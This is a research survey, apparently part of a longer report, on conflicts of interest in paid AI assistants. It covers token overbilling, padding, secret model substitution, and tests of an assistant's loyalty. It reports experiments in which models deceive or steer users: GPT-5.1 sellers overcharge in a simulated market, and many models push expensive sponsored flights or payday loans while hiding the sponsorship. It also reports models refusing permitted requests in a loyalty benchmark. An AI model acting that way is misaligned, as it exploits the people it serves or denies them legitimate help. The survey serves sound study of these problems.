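*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows how a supplier can sell too much reasoning even when it has a competitor. In the paper's example, two suppliers each charge 25% more than their costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| Supplier and effort | Accuracy | Price | User's gain after paying | Supplier's profit if chosen |
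|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short reasoning | 70% | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| A, long reasoning | 90% | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| B, short reasoning | 50% | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| B, long reasoning | 95% | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The user would do best with short reasoning from A. But A can choose to offer only long reasoning and still be a better deal than B. Doing so earns A another 19 cents, which quadruples its profit, and leaves the user 54 cents worse off. The researchers also simulated markets using small open models and assumed values for accuracy. The best possible total of users' gains and suppliers' profits was up to 19% higher than the total these markets reached.

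### Billing by the token or by the character

Payment by the token also gives providers an incentive to overcharge. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, but the same letters could form four. The user sees only the word, so a dishonest provider could report the larger number. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a bill is the sum of a price for each token, the only way to remove this incentive is to base those prices on the characters in the token. The simplest version charges the same price for every character, and users can count the characters themselves.

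A provider could switch from charging per token to charging per character and keep the same average profit margin by basing the new price on its usual ratio of tokens to characters. In a test with a small Llama model and a 20% margin, 92.4% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable answers had fewer characters per token than average, as answers to non-English questions often do, so a provider might have a reason to serve speakers of some languages less well.

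The paper acknowledges that charging by the character doesn't stop a supplier from making its answers wordier. It also does little about reasoning that users can't see. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden tokens often made up more than 90% of the tokens on a bill. For four OpenAI reasoning models, the hidden reasoning was 25 to 46 times as long as the answer. If a provider charged only for the characters in the answer, it would have to cover the cost of the reasoning, which would give it an incentive to do too little. If it also charged for the reasoning, users would again have to trust its count.

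### What users can check

Users can't easily work out how large their bill should be. Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the length of a model's reasoning from the lengths of the question and answer. On four sets of problems, only 20 to 29% of its predictions came within 25% of the actual length. According to *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a dishonest provider can also defeat audits that rely on evidence held by the provider.

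Padding is easier to detect without the provider's help. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user sends each of 20 questions twice, once as usual and once with an addition that should lengthen the answer. If the service already pads its answers, the addition lengthens them less.

In trials with four open models, the test raised an alarm 85.1% of the time, averaged over levels of padding from occasional to constant. The false alarm rate averaged less than 2%. The test also raised an alarm for seven of 15 real third-party services offering models from the GPT family. Those services weren't open to inspection, so the alarms don't prove that anyone padded answers deliberately.

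The test takes 40 requests. At 500 tokens per answer, these would use 20,000 tokens, a quarter of the woman's monthly allotment. A group of 200 people could share one test, using 100 tokens each. Chen and colleagues also recommend spending limits, which reduce the possible loss but can't reveal padding.

### Weaker models under the same name

One form of undertreatment is serving a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A provider may replace the model for every request or only for some. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that either can result from misrepresentation, a configuration mistake or an effort to control costs.

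Most evidence of substitution concerns intermediaries. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account. They trained classifiers to recognize each model by its answers. When they requested GPT-5 from OpenAI's own service, the classifiers attributed 97% of the answers to GPT-5. The share was below half on three of the nine gateways that offered the model, and only 13% on one of those three.

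For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. But a correct bill is weak evidence that a gateway used the model the customer requested. The gateway with the 13% result for GPT-5 billed correctly for GPT-4o, although the classifier recognized only 47% of its GPT-4o answers, compared with 98% on the official service.

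*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of AI model access, which attract people who can't afford the official services or can't get them where they live. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers treat these results as evidence of a mismatch with the official models, not of the sellers' intentions. A customer who suspected fraud would often have nobody to pursue, since individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers the study found.

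These studies don't show how large AI companies treat subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee. The companies have an incentive to make their models reason less, because the fee stays the same however long a model reasons. Routing gives them a way to do it. *Test-Time Compute Games* notes that GPT-5, for example, uses real-time routing to adjust how deeply it reasons. But routing may also serve the user well, since a simple question needs only a short answer. To find out whether the payment scheme makes a difference, a researcher would have to compare how much a company's model reasons about the same questions under flat and metered plans.

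### AI sellers in a simulated market

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested what AI models do when they can exploit a buyer's ignorance. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had an equal chance of a big or a small problem and gained $10 if a seller solved it. A treatment that cost the seller $6 solved either problem, and one that cost $2 solved only the small one. The game is based on an experiment with human players in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

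In one-round games with no rules against cheating, sellers with no stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Telling sellers to care about fairness, or about the combined gain of buyer and seller, removed nearly all the cheating, though those told to care about fairness still sometimes overtreated. Letting buyers see which treatment they received did little to make sellers honest. Requiring sellers to solve the problem ended undertreatment, but sellers without a fairness goal mostly went on overcharging. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports the same result under such a rule.

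The sellers had instructions to find a strategy for playing a game, so an assistant told to serve someone might behave differently. Still, one sentence in a supplier's instructions was enough to change whose interests the model pursued. A rule that makes sellers responsible for solving the problem would also be hard to apply to a benefits appeal, because even a well-prepared appeal can fail.

### Better ways to pay

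A sponsor could pay for compute at cost and add a fixed fee for each person, so that the supplier makes the same profit from a short job as from a long one. In the theory behind Erlei and Meub's game, competition leads sellers to do something similar when buyers can see which treatment they receive. Sellers charge $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, so they earn $1 from either and have no reason to recommend the wrong one. Few of the AI sellers set prices this way, so it would be safer to write equal margins into the contract. A government buying for millions of people could insist on this, but a single holder could not. The supplier would still need a reason to keep costs down, so it could bear a small share of them, as in a mixed scheme.

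*Test-Time Compute Games* proposes an auction instead. Suppliers bid a price and a level of quality. The best offer wins, and the winner is paid an amount that leaves the user with as much value as the second-best offer would have given. This can make a market more efficient without helping the person who has the allotment. In the two-supplier example, A would win with short reasoning, and the total gain would rise from 80 cents to $1.15. But A would receive 90 cents for the job, leaving the user with a gain of 50 cents, slightly less than the 55 cents she got when A sold her too much reasoning.

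An open meter would show which model did each job, how long it reasoned and how many tokens it used. This would make overcharging and substitution harder, provided the figures don't come from the supplier alone. Hoque and colleagues call for evidence outside the supplier's control, for example from a third party that runs the work again. Secure hardware could also certify which model ran, and Sun and colleagues report a loss of speed of under 3%. But padding would still go undetected if the advertised model wrote every word.

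An independent assistant would remove the conflict of interest more directly. Most doctors don't own a pharmacy, so they earn nothing from an extra prescription. Similarly, a company could provide the assistant for a fixed fee and buy compute from other companies on the holder's behalf, as long as it accepted no commissions from them.

This separation uses up some of the allotment, because the independent assistant has to read the person's files before it can judge how much work a job deserves. The assistant would also have to be good at buying. The AI buyers in Erlei and Meub's experiment paid attention to prices but not to what sellers gained from each treatment. In one version of the game, buyers could recognize self-interested sellers from earlier rounds, yet the four buyers earned only $55 in total over 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

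A right to change provider gives suppliers a reason to treat people well, but only if customers can tell good service from bad. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models a market in which seeking another expert is costly, and finds that overtreatment and undertreatment can occur together. Consumers can be worse off when more experts are honest, because consumers then accept recommendations more readily and the remaining dishonest experts take advantage. A right to switch would therefore be more useful alongside published comparisons of how suppliers perform.

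The right also has to cover a person's files and a record of the work so far, along with the unused units. If a woman leaves her supplier halfway through an appeal without these, the next assistant will use up part of her allotment repeating the work. Even with good records, the new assistant will use some units to read them. A sponsor could provide a few extra units for this reading, perhaps only once a year so that people don't switch just to collect them.

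The gain from unspent allotments is easier to remove. A sponsor could commit to putting the unspent money into the next month's allotments, or to giving the lapsed units to a pool. It would then save nothing by discouraging people from using their units. A supplier paid in advance would still save money by doing less work, so the contract should also require it to refund the cost of unused units.

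## How sponsors can steer what the assistant recommends

A sponsor can gain from what an assistant recommends as well as from how much compute it uses. Steering occurs when the sponsor's interest changes which options, facts or questions the assistant presents to the principal. For example, a booking site might earn a commission from one airline. Without lying, its assistant could recommend that airline's flight, omit the price of a cheaper one, or ask the traveller about legroom because the airline offers plenty of it.

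A sponsor can steer a model most directly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model and that users normally don't see. A sponsor can also train the model to favour certain products or opinions. Or it can control the tools and data the model uses, so that the model gives an accurate summary of a biased list. Training is probably the hardest to detect, because it leaves no instruction for an auditor to find. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the concern that users can't know whether a model trained to earn advertising revenue puts accuracy first. Most experiments use prompts, which researchers can change without retraining the model.

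### A sponsored flight at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven conflicts between a user and a company that advertises through its assistant. It draws on American advertising rules and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs.

| Situation | Better for the user | Better for the company |
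|---|---|---|
| Two products are equal, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommend the cheaper one | Recommend the sponsored one |
| The user asks to buy an unsponsored product | Buy it | Bring up a sponsored alternative |
| The user is choosing between two products | Describe both honestly | Flatter the sponsored one or lie about it |
| The assistant recommends a sponsored product | Disclose the sponsorship | Keep quiet about it |
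| The sponsored product has a flaw | Mention the flaw | Leave it out |
| The assistant can do the task itself | Do it | Send the user to a sponsored service |
| A sponsored service would probably harm the user | Help without it | Recommend it |

The researchers tested 23 models, mostly as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but let it decide. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

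In the main test, each model recommended one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In the second test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Those responses hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time, although the researchers found no false statements about the flights.

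Another test involved payday lenders, which offer short-term, high-cost loans to people who need cash urgently. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt told the model to promote the lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested promoted them at least 60% of the time.

| Model | Chose the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when offering an alternative | Promoted a payday lender |
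|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

A model that resists one kind of steering may not resist another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted a lender, but it nearly always failed to mention that a flight was sponsored. GPT-5.1 usually promoted lenders, but it never advertised a sponsored study service when a user brought a maths problem. Claude advertised the service in 25% of its answers and Grok in 47%, though every model also solved the problem.

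*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the study shows only that models follow instructions, and that a user may prefer a more expensive airline. The blog is right that the results don't show the companies' own products steering users. But the prompt was a suggestion, and models responded to it very differently, so their own tendencies mattered too. The results also show that an operator could get most of these models to steer users with a few sentences.

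### Asking for a comparison table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models. Ten were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and two were older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700.

The researchers then added a request of up to 30 tokens to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models.

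The table itself may not be the main reason the rates fell. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table reduced them to 2.4% and 6.5%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser left them at 20.1% and 16.5%, so giving the model a clear criterion worked better than asking it to take an independent role. Someone on an allotment could save such a request as a standing instruction, which would use very little compute. But "cheapest" is a poor criterion for choosing a lawyer, and a table can't include flights that the booking site has withheld from the assistant.

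The fall in sponsored recommendations is better established than the starting rates. Three models judged the same replies from the open models and put the starting rate at 47%, 65% and 71%, but all three put it below 2% after the request for a table. Their estimates of hidden sponsorship varied even more, from 5% to 34% of the replies. Wu and colleagues also relied on a model to judge hidden sponsorship, so those figures are less secure than their figures for flight choices.

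Maier and colleagues didn't try the table on harmful products. Without it, the open models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. A program counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". That would include warnings, but a check of 30 replies suggested that warnings were rare. The researchers argue that comparisons won't protect people in financial distress because they can't shop around. This seems too pessimistic, since a table showing the total cost of each loan might deter some people. But they would have to know to ask for it, and safer models would protect those who don't.

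### What the gap between rich and poor promises

On average, the models in Wu and colleagues' study recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time. The lower average offers little protection to a person with only an allotment, because eight of the 23 models still recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users more than half the time. When a user asked for a different airline, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 Next brought up the sponsored alternative more often to poorer users than to richer ones if the models reasoned before answering.

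The models may also be responding to the chance of a sale. When users could afford only the cheaper flight, the average rate of sponsored recommendations was 21%. When they could afford neither, it was 31.5%. One version of Grok recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users 93% of the time. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15% of trials to a user with $500, but in about 70% to a user with $5,000, even though someone with $5,000 in savings could not easily absorb the extra cost.

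A model can adjust to a user's poverty only if it can detect that poverty. The experiments included the user's wealth or clues to it, such as an occupation, but a short question about a lease may include neither.

A person with no money may still have compute that a sponsor wants. If allotments can be resold, a lender could offer 50 units today in return for 80 next month. This would be a payday loan in compute, and most of the models promoted payday loans to the people who could least afford them. Barring people from pledging future allotments, as a spendthrift trust would, protects them more reliably than counting on a model not to recommend such loans.

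### Persuasion that people don't notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured people's choices, whereas the flight experiments measured models' recommendations. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

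Afterwards, participants named any books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
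| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the model to persuade people made them much more likely to choose sponsored books, while putting those books first in a chat made little difference. A warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the model's influence. Models praised sponsored books lavishly, but the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. Readers can't tell from a label on one book that the assistant has undersold the rest. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average, so an allotment holder would use roughly 90 extra tokens on each.

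The researchers measured whether people valued the book they had picked by letting them swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion and by about 1 point in the search group.

Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models genuinely convinced people. But steering could do little harm in this experiment. The books came from readers' lists of the decade's best, the sponsored ones were no worse on average, and nobody paid for their choice. The result suggests that steering people between good, roughly equal options may do them little harm. It doesn't apply when an assistant recommends a flight at twice the price or talks someone out of a benefits appeal.

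### Assigned roles and selective questions

Telling an assistant whom it works for changes its recommendations, though not reliably. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time by default, 47% when told to serve only the booking site, and 26% when told to serve only the customer. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to put only the user first. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) cites an experiment in which Wadi and Ma varied whom a shopping agent worked for and found that the assigned role led to a bias toward sponsored products.

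Li's experiment shows how a sponsor could influence a recommendation through the question the assistant asks beforehand. In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but one is much more comfortable and the other is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the third feature can honestly answer "comfort", and a recommender that has no information about the sponsor will then choose the wrong pair.

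Li ran 40 such cases with simulated shoppers whose preferences Li had fixed in advance. After a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioning model that the platform would benefit from one product, while asking it to remain helpful, changed no choices. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. With that instruction, 12 shoppers got a worse product than after the neutral question, and none got a better one.

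The shoppers and their preferences were artificial, and only an explicit instruction to leave out the rival's strength did any harm. Still, a transcript of such a conversation can look proper. A judging model reviewed a random 20 of the 40 conversations with one-sided questions and rated every recommendation consistent with the visible evidence, including five that left the shopper noticeably worse off than the best choice would have. It did flag that the questions had missed an important trade-off. A good clarifying question saves tokens, but an assistant that asks questions to benefit a sponsor would use the holder's tokens to collect misleading answers. A holder can partly protect herself by stating what matters most to her before the assistant asks.

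### Advertisements inside tools

Agents often get information from outside services, such as shops and travel databases, and some of these earn money from advertising. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined services that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found signs of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open connection points. This is a lower bound, because the study excluded services that require a login.

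Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsorship label, and 65% of the links hid where they led. Even when an ad is labelled, the user might never see the label, because it goes to the model, which may leave it out of its answer. American rules require clear disclosure of advertising, and EU rules also require an ad to show who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching this information to each result in a standard form, so that the user's app can display it whatever the model writes.

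*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports tests in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. A platform could therefore steer agents by selling endorsements instead of advertisements. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), sponsorship is especially hard to disclose when it influences which tool the agent uses or what it suggests doing next. For example, advice to check reviews before buying may be sensible, or it may be meant to send people to a particular review site.

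### When the state is the sponsor

All the experiments above concern commercial sponsors, but a state also has interests. In the three-job example, the government that funds the woman's allotment may also be her opponent in the benefits appeal. Without refusing to help, its assistant could leave out a ground of appeal or describe her chances as poor. If she gave up the appeal and used her units on the other two jobs, the expected value of her month would fall from 840 to 278.

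Most of the evidence on states concerns what their rules require. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. South Korea's minimum share for Korean models serves an industrial aim. The requirement affects which model answers a citizen, but it is public and doesn't specify what the model should recommend.

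A state could probably persuade people through an assistant. Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which models influenced voters and wrote effective pro-vaccination messages. But a rule against all official influence would go too far. A health ministry can openly advise people to get vaccinated, and an assistant can pass on that advice and attribute it to the ministry. The assistant is steering people if it presents the ministry's aim as its own neutral judgment or hides facts that weigh against it.

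Citizens may have remedies against a state, such as courts and elections, that customers lack against a company, but they can't easily change governments when an assistant treats them badly. Frazier's proposal to let people spend publicly funded tokens with any certified provider would help, as long as the state didn't certify only providers that do what it wants. Letting people use an independent assistant for disputes with the sponsor would be a stronger safeguard.

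### The case for advertising

Advertising could pay for AI use by people who can't afford it. In 2024, Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" but said he would accept them if nothing else could give everyone in the world access to great services (Total Retail's *OpenAI to test ads on ChatGPT*). When OpenAI announced its ad plans in January 2026, he argued that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying (Search Engine Journal).

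OpenAI began showing ads in the United States in February 2026, to adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads don't influence answers, they appear separately with a label, and advertisers can't read conversations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system for choosing ads, in which another model reads the conversation and suggests suitable ones. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an outside audit that found the ads below ChatGPT's answers and apart from the text. If the separation holds, it prevents the kind of steering in the flight and book experiments, where the same model gave advice and sold products.

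For *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues collected more than 18,000 human judgments of answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. People preferred labelled ads near the end, and tended to like an answer less when the ad was easier to notice. Advertisers want people to notice their ads, so a company that depends on advertisers will face pressure to move ads closer to the answer. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, written for a Canadian internet policy clinic, dfewer warns that advertisers become a second customer with more money than the user.

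Since September, OpenAI has been testing letting some people who click an ad talk to a "Sponsored Agent" working for the advertiser (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). These people know who sponsors the agent, but in the book experiment, knowing this did little to protect people from a persuasive model.

The rules on ads can also change quickly. OpenAI at first kept ads away from conversations about health and other sensitive subjects. By August, having changed its rules four times since March, it allowed some health and finance ads, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

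Other companies have taken different positions. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly dropped its sponsored follow-up questions (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*). Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, although it already showed them in the AI summaries on its search pages (Fortune, *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

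So far, ads could pay for a good deal of light chatbot use but not for many long agent jobs. By the end of August, OpenAI's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users and ads in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). That is about 7 cents per user a month, less than 1% of the $8 price of Go. The figure for people who see ads is higher, because the 1.2 billion includes paying customers and people in countries where ads had only just started. Ad revenue has also grown about tenfold since the spring.

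Advertisers may also be less interested in people with little money, unless the advertisers sell things such as high-cost loans. The first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads, which used 91 simulated accounts, found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads (Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*). This doesn't mean that their answers were worse.

Advertising might also improve free services. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that sells both ads and subscriptions. If better answers make ads more valuable, the platform has a reason to narrow the gap between its free and paid models. No evidence yet shows that advertising has this effect. Researchers could test for it by checking whether better service raises ad revenue per conversation.

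OpenAI already lets free users turn off ads in return for fewer messages a day. An allotment could offer a similar choice, such as 80 units without ads or 100 with them. In the three-job example, the extra 20 units would go to the benefits appeal and add about 50 to the woman's expected total of 840. Many people might sensibly accept the ads if they stay out of the answers. But if accepting gave the sponsor even a 10% chance of talking her out of the appeal, the expected loss would be about 56, more than the extra units would add.

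## How fidelity could be tested

People can't judge an assistant's fidelity by how satisfied they feel. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse deals without noticing. The average price was $24.18 when the seller had the stronger model and the buyer had the weaker one, compared with $18.63 when both had the stronger model. Anthropic could see the difference only because it ran the same market several times with different agents.

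A test of fidelity needs comparisons of this kind. For someone living on an allotment, it should cover at least five things: value lost through poor use of the allotment, honesty about how much of the allotment a task uses, the sponsor's influence, equal care for rich and poor, and resistance to the other side in a negotiation. An assistant can do well on some of these and badly on others.

### Value lost

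The most direct measure compares what the principal got from the allotment with the most she could have got from it:

loss = 1 − *V* / *V**

*V* is the value of the assistant's work over the month, and *V** is the value of the best use of the same allotment. In the three-job example, putting all 80 units into the benefits appeal gave 700 out of a possible 840, a loss of 17%.

Testers should calculate *V** for the model that the supplier advertises. Normally this is the same model being tested, so the loss reflects bad choices and not a lack of ability. But if the supplier secretly used a weaker model, calculating *V** for that model would lower both *V* and *V** and might hide the loss.

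*V** relies on hindsight, so even a careful assistant will often fall short of it. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* deals with a similar problem by scoring the process as well as the result. It compares each of an agent's actions with what a simple, sensible program would have done in the same position. When four models bargained on behalf of a buyer, GPT-4.1 made little effort to get a good price and got a poor one in 95% of tasks. The other three bargained diligently but still got poor prices in roughly 90% of tasks, so they need better negotiating skills.

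### Honesty about cost

For each job, testers can compare the assistant's estimate with the meter:

overrun = (units used − units estimated) / units estimated

A job that uses 16 units after an estimate of 10 has an overrun of 60%. Testers should look at individual jobs as well as the month's total, because a high estimate for one job can offset a low estimate for another in the total.

An accurate estimate doesn't show that the work was necessary. An assistant that predicts 40 units and uses 40 has no overrun, even if 10 would have been enough. A low overrun is therefore good evidence of fidelity only if the value lost is low too.

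### The sponsor-swap test

A sponsor-swap test repeats the same task and changes only the sponsor or its interests, keeping the principal's files, allotment and exact words the same. The wording matters because Maier and colleagues found that a request of about 30 tokens can nearly eliminate sponsored recommendations. Testers should also vary which brand is the sponsor, as Wu and colleagues did by choosing the sponsoring airlines at random. Otherwise they could mistake a model's bias toward one airline for the effect of sponsorship.

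The loss to the principal is

sponsor effect = (*V* with a neutral sponsor − *V* with the sponsor being tested) / *V**.

A neutral sponsor gains nothing from how much compute the assistant uses or what it recommends.

An assistant can favor its sponsor without reducing the principal's total, so testers should also count changes in its decisions. A model's decisions vary between runs even under identical conditions, and testers have to subtract this variation. If two runs with a neutral sponsor differ in 10% of decisions, and a sponsored run differs from a neutral one in 25%, the sponsor accounts for about 15 percentage points of the difference.

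The simplest way to change the sponsor is to describe a different one in the system prompt. This tests how the model responds to information about who pays, but not whether the supplier uses different settings on different payment plans. To check that, testers would have to send the same tasks to real metered and flat-fee plans, which may also differ in other ways.

### Equal care for rich and poor

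Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether agents treat people differently according to their wealth. They invented 32 people who covered every combination of five characteristics, such as being wealthy or in financial trouble, and having a chronic illness or not. The people made identical requests, and 13 models chose from the same 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programs. The researchers calculated

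price gap = average price recommended to richer people − average price recommended to poorer people.

Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer people. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Models could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the request. Hiding financial information removed most of the gap, but hiding other information could widen it. For example, hiding people's employment raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month.

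A price gap doesn't show who is worse off, because someone in financial trouble may be glad of a cheaper flight. The clearest failures came when people asked for the cheapest option and some models still took their wealth into account. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) makes a similar distinction about recommended places to visit. Suggesting more expensive places to richer people may serve them well, but some of the differences reflect assumptions about people that are unrelated to what they can afford.

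Models also adjust their explanations. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), all four models tested gave more complex explanations of science and mathematics to students with high family incomes than to those with lower ones. The difference could be small. For Indian students, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were 0.43 school grades more advanced for the higher-income group. A simpler explanation might help some students and hold others back.

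A better measure for allotments is

care gap = loss for the poorer person − loss for the richer person.

The test measures each person's loss against the best use of their own allotment. If two people have the same tasks, values and allotment, evidence of wealth in one person's inbox shouldn't change the loss. The test doesn't penalize the assistant for treating people differently with good reason, such as when someone with fewer units needs shorter work on every job.

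People also ask for help in different ways. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) used prompts written by survey respondents to simulate financial lives. Every group faced the same random changes in income, employment and investment returns, but prompts from people with low financial literacy led to less wealth. Testers could first word every user's request identically to isolate the effect of wealth, then use requests written by real people to see whether those who ask less skilfully get worse results.

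### Resistance to the other side

In a negotiation, the assistant should get as much as it can above the worst deal its principal would accept:

share of the gain = (*v* − *r*) / (*v** − *r*)

Here *r* is the worst acceptable deal, *v* is the deal reached, and *v** is the best deal a faithful agent could get. If a tenant would accept $200 and could get $500, an assistant that settles for $350 has captured half of the possible gain.

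Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, used this formula in 1,764 scripted negotiations over matters such as refunds, bills and deposits. A simple program that kept its principal's limit secret captured 70% of the gain on average. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit reduced this to zero, because the scripted opponent then offered exactly that amount. Liu notes that AI opponents often fail to use such information, so the result is close to a worst case.

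Counting completed deals would miss most of these problems. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of agreements involved a breach of duty, such as revealing the limit or accepting an offer without the required approval. Testers should also treat the remaining balance of a person's allotment as a secret.

### What loyalty benchmarks have found

Li and Shi introduced PrincipalBench in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (June 2026). It has 75 conversations in which an agent represents one person while another party asks for private information or presses for concessions. An agent can fail by revealing a secret, putting one in a document, giving in, hinting that its principal is desperate, or mishandling a third person's information. Some conversations contain only legitimate requests from the principal, so an agent that refuses everything does badly.

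The main comparison tested 13 models on 36 of the conversations, each with three versions of the instructions. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GPT-5 failed in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%, mostly because they refused things their principal wanted. Adding seven written rules about loyalty cut one model's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5 mini's from 44% to 76%. A general instruction to be more loyal could therefore make an assistant less useful.

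Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built a larger benchmark in September 2026, with 10,298 cases of 42 kinds. Some cases test whether a reply reveals information that the other side could exploit:

leakage = sum of (importance × how much the reply reveals) / sum of importance

Leakage is the share of secret information that a reply reveals, with each secret weighted from 1 to 3 by importance. Suppose a tenant's secrets are her budget (3), her deadline (2) and her lack of alternatives (1). A reply that reveals the deadline and a third of the information about the budget has a leakage of (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1) / 6, or about 50%. Other cases test whether the agent still makes the right decision after reading fake reviews, invented endorsements and similar material.

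The researchers trained three small models, using another model to read each reply and guess the secrets. The reward was task progress minus half the leakage. In cases with manipulated information, the reward depended on the agent's decision and the evidence it cited.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before → after training | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
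| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after training | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin-8B, before → after training | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 19% | 65% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extra training | 11% | 66% | 88% |

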